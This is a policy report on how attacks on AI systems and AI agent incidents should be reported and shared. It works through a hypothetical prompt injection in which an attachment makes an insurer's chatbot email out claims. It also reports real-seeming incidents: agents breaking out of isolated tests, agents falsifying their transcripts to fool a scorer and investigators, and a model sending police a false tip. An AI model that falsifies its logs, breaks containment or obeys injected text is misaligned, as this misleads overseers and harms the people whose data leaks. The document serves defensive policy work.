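Fortune (2026) reported that, a few days after OpenAI's first statement, AI executives were demanding more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

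Requests for attack reports cover both what evidence a company must preserve and how much of it others should see. Releasing everything could expose passwords, private data and attack methods that still work elsewhere. But if a company keeps only what it intends to publish, it cannot correct its account later, and nobody can check that account.

METR's investigation is an example of a middle course. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the messages and the agents' unedited reasoning. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

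METR's investigation gave the public more reason to trust the account than OpenAI's word alone. But OpenAI decided what data to provide and could remove any non-public information. METR admits that its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the rest. While editing, it also considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its findings, and its openness about these limits lets readers judge them. A field in shared reports for how investigators obtained and analysed the evidence would make such openness normal practice.

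#### Sorting the insurer's evidence

The insurer should keep the original attachment, everything the chatbot read, the exact adapter it was running, the logs and the approval records. It should store copies where neither the chatbot nor an intruder can change them, and record their hashes. If a supplier hosts the model, the insurer should also ask the supplier to preserve that version. OpenAI put its research model into restricted storage instead of deleting it, which at least leaves open an outside investigation. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

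Other defenders need only part of this information. The insurer could privately send them the hidden instructions, the sender's address and the web addresses involved. The public version could describe the type of attack, the conditions that made it possible and the temporary protection. The insurer could publish the exact instructions once they no longer give attackers an advantage, without waiting for a complete fix that may never come.

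Even with names removed, a report about "a pet insurer in Luxembourg" might identify the company, and an unusual claim might identify a customer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends avoiding free text in standard reports and using categories broad enough that several reports fall into each. This is sensible for statistics but doesn't work for warnings, because the second insurer needs the wording of the attack. The reporting insurer should therefore check that wording by hand for personal data and share it separately from the statistical form.

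Trade secrets cause a similar conflict. Bieringer and colleagues note that releasing a model's weights would make an attack easier to reproduce but could give away the company's main asset. They suggest identifying the exact model version without sharing the weights, or using a trusted third party. Their taxonomy also has a field for the entire system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The insurer's prompt might reveal how it detects fraud, so the insurer would do better to share only the lines that affected the attack.

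Analysing evidence of an attack can also disclose it to outsiders. Hugging Face first tried to study the intruder's logs with commercial AI models, which meant sending attack commands to outside companies. The companies' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, so the logs and the credentials in them stayed there. Anyone who processes incident reports with a hosted model could likewise disclose evidence or have their requests blocked.

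### How attackers can exploit logs and reports

An investigator cannot assume that an agent's log is true. In the Hugging Face case, agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. The falsification mostly targeted the test's scorer, but a false log also misleads investigators.

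The best protection is a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as the log of the insurer's claims database. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from the agent's logs, which it compared with logs from its own servers. A hash of the chatbot's log would prove only that nobody had changed the log after the insurer calculated the hash, so it would not reveal a false entry that the chatbot had made earlier.

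An attacker who knows the reporting form can plan around it. If reports cover tool calls but not changes to memory, for example, an attacker might carry out the important step by changing memory. The form has to be public for companies to use it, so keeping it secret is not a good solution. Companies can reduce the problem by keeping more records than the form requires.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that someone could attack a company that has a legal duty to report, purely to force it to make confidential information public. The safest response is to leave that information out of the form, since even a confidential report may leak.

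Even publishing only totals can reveal that someone has reported an attack. Suppose a reporting body publishes a category's total once it contains at least five reports. A rival could file four false reports about pet insurers. If the category then appears, the rival knows that somebody has filed a real one. Checking who files each report would stop this, but would make anonymous reporting harder.

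A thief could also smuggle out stolen data by hiding it in a report's ordinary-looking text, and longer reports have room for more. If an AI agent reads incoming reports, the attack text in them may hijack that agent too. The body that distributes reports should keep attack text in a separate, clearly marked file, and any agent that reads it should have no access to confidential data or outgoing email.

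### A minimum report

Combining the 2024 taxonomy with the additions for agents would give a form with 47 fields, too many for a company to fill in during an attack. The proposal below requires only what another defender needs, plus enough to correct and count the reports. A company may answer "unknown" in any required field, or "withheld" if it gives a reason.

| Field | Status | Who sees it | Main disagreement |
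|---|---|---|---|
| Report number, version and links to related reports | Required | Everyone | Whether linked breaches count as one attack |
| Contact | Required | Receiving body | ETSI requires a name and address; Bieringer and colleagues allow anonymity |
| Dates of start, discovery and containment | Required | Everyone | What counts as the start |
| Outcome: successful attack, near miss or authorised test | Required | Everyone | Whether the last two count as incidents |
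| Type of attack and short description | Required | Everyone | Which list of attack types to use |
| Affected product and model, with versions and file hashes | Required | Affected companies; everyone if there is a public danger | How much a hosted model's supplier must reveal |
| Access the attacker used | Required | Everyone | Little, but often unknown at first |
| Attack text, addresses and other clues | Required | Selected defenders at first | When to publish them |
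| Conditions for the attack and temporary protection | Required | Everyone | How to judge whether other systems are exposed |
| Evidence kept, its sources and known gaps | Required | Receiving body | How long to keep it |
| Agent's tools, identity, delegation and actual autonomy | Required for agents | Selected defenders | How much detail to demand |
| Parent model and known descendants | Required if the flaw is in a model or its training data | Everyone | Whether lineage is a trade secret |
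| Harm | Optional at first | Everyone, in broad categories | ETSI requires its type and severity |
| Causes and results of repeated tests | Optional at first | Everyone | How much proof is enough |
| Attacker's identity | Optional | Receiving body | Whether to collect it at all |
| Full trace and context | Keep, but do not submit routinely | Investigators | Who may demand access |

Hugging Face could have completed most of this form on 16 July. It would have entered "unknown" for the model, but the clues it listed might have helped OpenAI find its own server sooner. OpenAI could have filed a near-miss report in May, recording in the rows for agents that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.

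Making it optional to report harm will be controversial, because governments and the public reasonably want to know who suffered. But the first insurer may need weeks to find out which customers' data the fraudster misused, and the second insurer's chatbot is exposed in the meantime. The first insurer can add the harm in a later version of the report. Hugging Face likewise disclosed the intrusion while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

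The length of the form is also debatable. Bieringer and colleagues concede that their questions could be a bureaucratic burden and describe their taxonomy as an ideal rather than a minimum. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also leaves open which fields to require. The argument for requiring more fields is that people tend to leave optional ones blank, as they have in the AI Incident Database. For most of the missing detail, though, requiring companies to keep the evidence would do more good than requiring them to submit it, because an investigator can ask for a trace months after an attack as long as the company saved it.

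## Who should report, to whom, how fast and with what protection

Suppose the first insurer completes such a report two days after the fraudster's attachment made its chatbot email out 40 claims. The report would help every other insurer with a similar chatbot. But the first insurer already knows how the attack worked, so it would gain little by sending the report, and it could lose customers and lawsuits by doing so.

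### Why a company may stay silent

Some invented figures show the problem. Say the report would save each of 50 other insurers $20,000, or $1 million in total. It would cost the first insurer $200,000 in legal fees, damages and lost business, and bring it $10,000 worth of useful advice. The first insurer will report only if

own gain + expected penalty for silence > cost of reporting.

Without a penalty it keeps quiet, and the others lose more than five times what its silence saves.

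A government can fine those who conceal attacks. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. To make reporting cheaper than concealment, the fine has to exceed $950,000 if outsiders would discover one concealed attack in five, and $9.5 million if they would discover one in 50. An attack on a chatbot can look like an ordinary mistake, so the chance of discovery may be low and fines alone may not be enough.

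A government can also make reporting cheaper, for instance by barring lawyers from using the report in court. This encourages reporting even if nobody would otherwise have discovered the attack. But part of the $200,000 is compensation for policyholders whose claims leaked, and a law that cancelled that compensation would make other insurers safer at those policyholders' expense.

Share prices offer some evidence that companies behave this way. In a 2018 paper, the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Gilad Livne compared cyberattacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld and others later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and 3.6% after the withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Some of the difference may come from investors punishing the concealment,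 which would give companies a reason to report.

CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Those last cases are the most telling, because the companies disclosed the breakouts only when they could no longer keep them secret.

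The other delays are harder to interpret. For 72 days, nobody detected the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police, so the company could not have reported it during that time. Fear of bad publicity better explains delays after detection, but some of that time also goes to honest investigation. Incentives may still affect detection, since a company that fears bad publicity has less reason to look for incidents. The record contains only incidents that eventually became public, so it probably makes the companies look more open than they are.

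### MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum

MITRE, which keeps the catalogue of weaknesses, opened a service called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 with more than a dozen companies, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident through a web form. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with a group of trusted contributors. Organisations that submit incidents can be considered for that group. Access to other companies' reports rewards contributors, which raises the "own gain" in the formula.

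This channel suits the first insurer well because it deals with attacks on AI systems in use and is open to companies that only deploy them. It is hard to judge whether the channel works, because MITRE does not seem to have published how many reports it receives.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the largest AI developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, and the agreement includes protections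 for intellectual property and against breaches of antitrust law.

The forum reports "promising" results from the first year, including concrete security improvements at member companies, but the brief describes none of them. The insurer cannot join, so it would benefit only if its model's supplier were a member and used the information to make the model more robust.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

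The most detailed plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 members, proposed on 4 August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the plan's drafters. Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but organizations that joined would accept a duty to report.

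According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any incident in which an AI system does one of the following:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a belief that the target was simulated does not excuse a failure to report. That rule addresses the 2026 breakouts, since some of them happened in tests that were supposed to be isolated.

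Members would have to preserve prompts, agent traces and tool calls, together with the identities, permissions and credentials involved. The timetable, from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, has several stages:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
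| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

The first insurer's attack would qualify because the chatbot exposed confidential information. An injection that only made the chatbot misstate a policy might not, even though other insurers would want to know about it.

The timetable is also slow for warning others. If the first insurer discovered the attack on a Thursday, its report to SAFE would be due the following Wednesday. The second insurer would not hear about the attack any sooner, because it is not yet an affected organisation. In the meantime, the fraudster could send the same attachment to every insurer in the country.

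SAFE gives its members no formal legal protection. Julien Soriano, an NVIDIA executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. His account is weak evidence, because NVIDIA helped write the proposal and no member had yet had to report anything embarrassing.

Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, although breakouts by their agents were among the events that preceded the proposal. Without them, SAFE could still collect reports from companies that use their models, but it would probably miss incidents that occur while the two companies develop those models. On the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments in September 2026, and there has been no public sign since then that SAFE has begun to take reports.

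### Legal duties in December 2026

Six sets of rules come closest to requiring reports of attacks on AI. Three are not yet in force for anyone, and one is a code that companies choose to sign.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover attacks on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73. Waits for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority; the EU's AI Office for some systems | Only if the attack causes one of these harms |
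| EU general-purpose AI code of practice. In use since August 2025 by companies that signed it | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, including theft of weights |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act. Reporting in force since 11 September 2026 | An attacker exploits a vulnerability in a digital product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix, or a month after the notification of a severe incident | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes for software supplied to users; not always for hosted services |
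| California's SB 53. In force since 1 January 2026 | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous loss of control; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the urgent case | Only the gravest |
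| New York's RAISE Act. Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, after amendments | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Only the gravest |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA). Still under White House review in November 2026 | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | Yes, if the effects are substantial |

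In 2026, lawmakers delayed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August of that year. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, lists incident reporting among the rules that the delay affects. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however, have had a separate legal duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the code of practice mainly fills in the details.

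When a company builds an AI system on its own model, incidents involving that system will go to the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments give the office exclusive supervision of such systems and of AI built into very large online platforms.

CIRCIA could eventually have the widest reach. CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House a year later. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

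#### Which duties apply to the insurer?

The first insurer would have almost none of these duties. A chatbot that looks up car insurance claims is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The code and the two state laws apply to developers of very large models.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) notes that software that people only access remotely is not necessarily a product under the act, so the insurer's website chatbot would probably fall outside it. If the fraudster had exploited a flaw in software the insurer had installed, the software's manufacturer would have to report.

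CIRCIA applies to financial services but covers only substantial incidents, and a leak of 40 claims might be too small. An incident must also be an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" information or a system, so a blocked email would not count. A company with shares on a US exchange must disclose a material incident within four business days of judging it material, but a leak of 40 claims would rarely matter to investors.

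If the insurer operates in the EU, the law most likely to apply is an older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives a company 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a leak of personal data, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority would learn how many people the leak affected and what the insurer had done about it. But the second insurer would not receive the instructions that were in the attachment.

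Reporting duties can also miss incidents at AI developers. As far as anyone knows, the intrusion at Hugging Face killed or injured nobody, so a duty written like the one in California's SB 53 might not have required a report unless the agents' conduct met the narrow test for deception. SB 53 covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if somebody is hurt as a result, a condition the European code does not impose.

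#### When the clock starts

Short deadlines have limited effect because they run from when the company recognises an incident, not from when it happens. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. Under CIRCIA, the deadline runs from when the company reasonably believes that one has occurred. A company that took 72 days to notice its model's actions could therefore still meet a 72-hour deadline, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to keep and check logs.

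The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline can also be too short if the form assumes that the company already knows the cause. A rushed company will then guess. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this by requiring little at first. In the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer has to name the member states where the product is available and, for a severe incident, say whether it suspects a malicious act. It does not have to give the cause until the final report.

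#### What happens to a report

A company that reports to an authority may receive no information in return. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as mostly one-way, from industry to government, while information sharing goes in every direction. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a somewhat better arrangement, in which the team that receives a notification passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is sold, though it may delay this for justified security reasons. Authorities still have to turn what they learn into warnings that companies can use.

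The portals also have practical limits. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that manufacturers must type each notification into a web form because software cannot yet submit one. The platform will accept voluntary reports of near misses only in a later phase. In the US, CISA introduced a new form on 9 November on which companies indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A prompt injection could count as hacking or social engineering, so two companies could report the same attack under different categories.

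### Legal protection and the White House task force

American companies that share threat information rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act had not lapsed in early December 2026, but it was due to expire after 11 December. It had already lapsed twice:

- It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November.
- It ran out again on 30 January 2026. A law signed on 3 February restored it retroactively until 30 September.
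- A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December.

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun its debate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not accept a long renewal without a free speech provision.

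Federal funding expires on the same day as the act. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that lawmakers had not agreed on a plan, though another stopgap bill seemed inevitable. Such bills have extended the act so far, so another short extension is more likely than a long one.

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the act's legal protections. Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law. Companies are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes or for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Journalists and rivals cannot obtain the shared material through freedom of information requests, and sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.

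These rules protect the act of sharing. They would not stop a policyholder from suing the first insurer over the leaked claim, so they remove only part of the insurer's $200,000 cost. They cover "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and the attachment's hidden instructions would probably qualify as an indicator. A report about an agent that broke out without an attacker is less certain to qualify in full.

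An expiry date every few months weakens even this protection. A lawyer who does not know whether the act will be in force next month has good reason to advise against sharing information. The uncertainty also affects Gold Eagle, the US Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say the programme depends on the act's protections.

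The White House's AI task force has discussed reporting but has not announced a duty to report. CNA reported that at the 12 November meeting, members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and how to let critical-infrastructure companies describe attacks without fear of legal consequences.

On 3 December the task force agreed dates with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. All five commitments are voluntary, and none is a promise to report incidents. The controls could still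 help with detection because, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are supposed to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.

### What aviation and other industries learned

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a failure much like that of the two insurers. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misread the instructions for an approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, a TWA crew misread the same instructions, descended too early and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

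The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. People have since filed more than two million reports.

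American aviation uses confidential, voluntary reports for near misses but compulsory, public investigations for accidents. After an accident, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and the board investigates and publishes its findings. Victims can still sue for damages, but the board's conclusions about the cause cannot be used as evidence.

Denmark tried a third combination. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, but kept the reports confidential and protected controllers who reported promptly. Before then, controllers risked punishment if they reported their own errors, and the press could obtain the reports. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. Controllers did not start making that many more errors in a year, so most such events must have gone unreported before.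 Because the law made these changes at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from compulsion and how much from protection.

Cyber insurers could encourage reporting by offering a discount to clients that report attacks on their AI systems. The nuclear industry already uses a similar financial incentive. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and circulates lessons from incidents. The industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a plant that ignores the lessons can pay more.

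The best-known case for public reporting comes from American state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%, a modest benefit. The notices alert victims to protect themselves, but they seldom include details of how the attacker got in that other companies could use.

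### Where the analogies fail

Criminals can learn from reports of attacks on AI, so a warning that helps another insurer can also teach a new fraudster the trick. Such reports may have to stay among defenders until they have protected themselves. Aviation can publish its lessons freely once names are removed, because hazards such as mountains don't change in response to safety reports.

The AI schemes also differ from NASA's in who reports. NASA mostly hears from individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, whose penalties the FAA can waive. In the AI schemes, the reporter is usually a company that faces customers, shareholders and courts in several countries, and no single agency can promise to protect it from all of them. A closer copy of NASA's system would let an engineer at the insurer report without the insurer's approval, but the engineer would need protection from the insurer and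 might reveal customers' data.

Another NVIDIA executive, Justin Boitano, compares the harness, the software around an agent that can observe everything it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is useful but too generous, because flight recorders are compulsory, follow common standards and are built to survive a crash. An aircraft also cannot edit its own recording, whereas agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified parts of their transcripts. SAFE would also lack an accident investigator's power to seize records and question the people involved.

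A duty to report crashes works well in aviation because an airline cannot hide a crash, but an attack on an AI system can go unnoticed. An insurer, for example, may never learn that an injection made its chatbot refuse a valid claim. Companies that use AI also have less reason to cooperate with each other than nuclear operators do. An accident at one nuclear plant threatens public support for every plant, whereas a leak at one insurer may send its customers to a competitor.

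### What to require and what to keep confidential

The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reporting to cover a narrow set of incidents and reporting of near misses to be voluntary. It argues that if the law covers every anomaly, authorities will receive too many reports to act on, and companies will stop sharing early warning signs for fear of triggering a formal duty to report. The forum's members benefit from narrow laws because they would have to comply with them. The argument about volume is still sound, because a popular chatbot may receive hundreds of attempted prompt injections a day.

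Near misses are still worth reporting. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects them to be the most useful part of SAFE. Unlike a breach, an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary doesn't make the news.

If managers withhold information about serious attacks, as Amir and colleagues concluded, purely voluntary reporting is likely to miss the worst cases. The law should therefore require a report when an attack on an AI system exposes other people's data, gives the attacker control of somebody else's system or steals a model's weights. California requires a report of stolen weights only after a death or injury, which is too late to warn anyone. Reporting failed attempts should remain voluntary, with legal protection for whoever reports them.

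Companies should be penalized for failing to report an attack, not for being attacked. The federal law CIRCIA has a sensible version of this rule. It will bar courts from admitting the required reports as evidence and regulators from basing enforcement on them, but anyone can still prove the underlying facts with other evidence. Policyholders could therefore still claim compensation under such a rule. A company that hides an incident can face a subpoena.

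Confidential reporting will probably bring in more reports, as it did in Denmark, but outsiders cannot check them, and a careless company could use confidentiality to protect its reputation. The receiving body could quickly publish a warning that does not name the company, then require a named account later if the attack harmed people outside it. SAFE's 30-day public report comes close to this, although a reluctant member could use the words "where appropriate" to avoid it.

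The FAA's experience suggests that the body that collects near-miss reports should not also punish companies. The AI Office may face this conflict, as it will supervise some of the systems whose incidents it hears about. A separate organisation could collect the near-miss reports and pass on only the lessons, as NASA does in aviation.

The first insurer should tell the affected policyholders and its model's supplier as soon as it is reasonably sure what happened, and send the attachment's instructions to a sharing body within 24 hours. The formal report to an authority can follow within 72 hours, with "unknown" wherever the insurer does not yet have an answer. Small companies will find even this hard without help, so the sharing body should forward the report to the authorities so that these companies don't have to fill in several forms.
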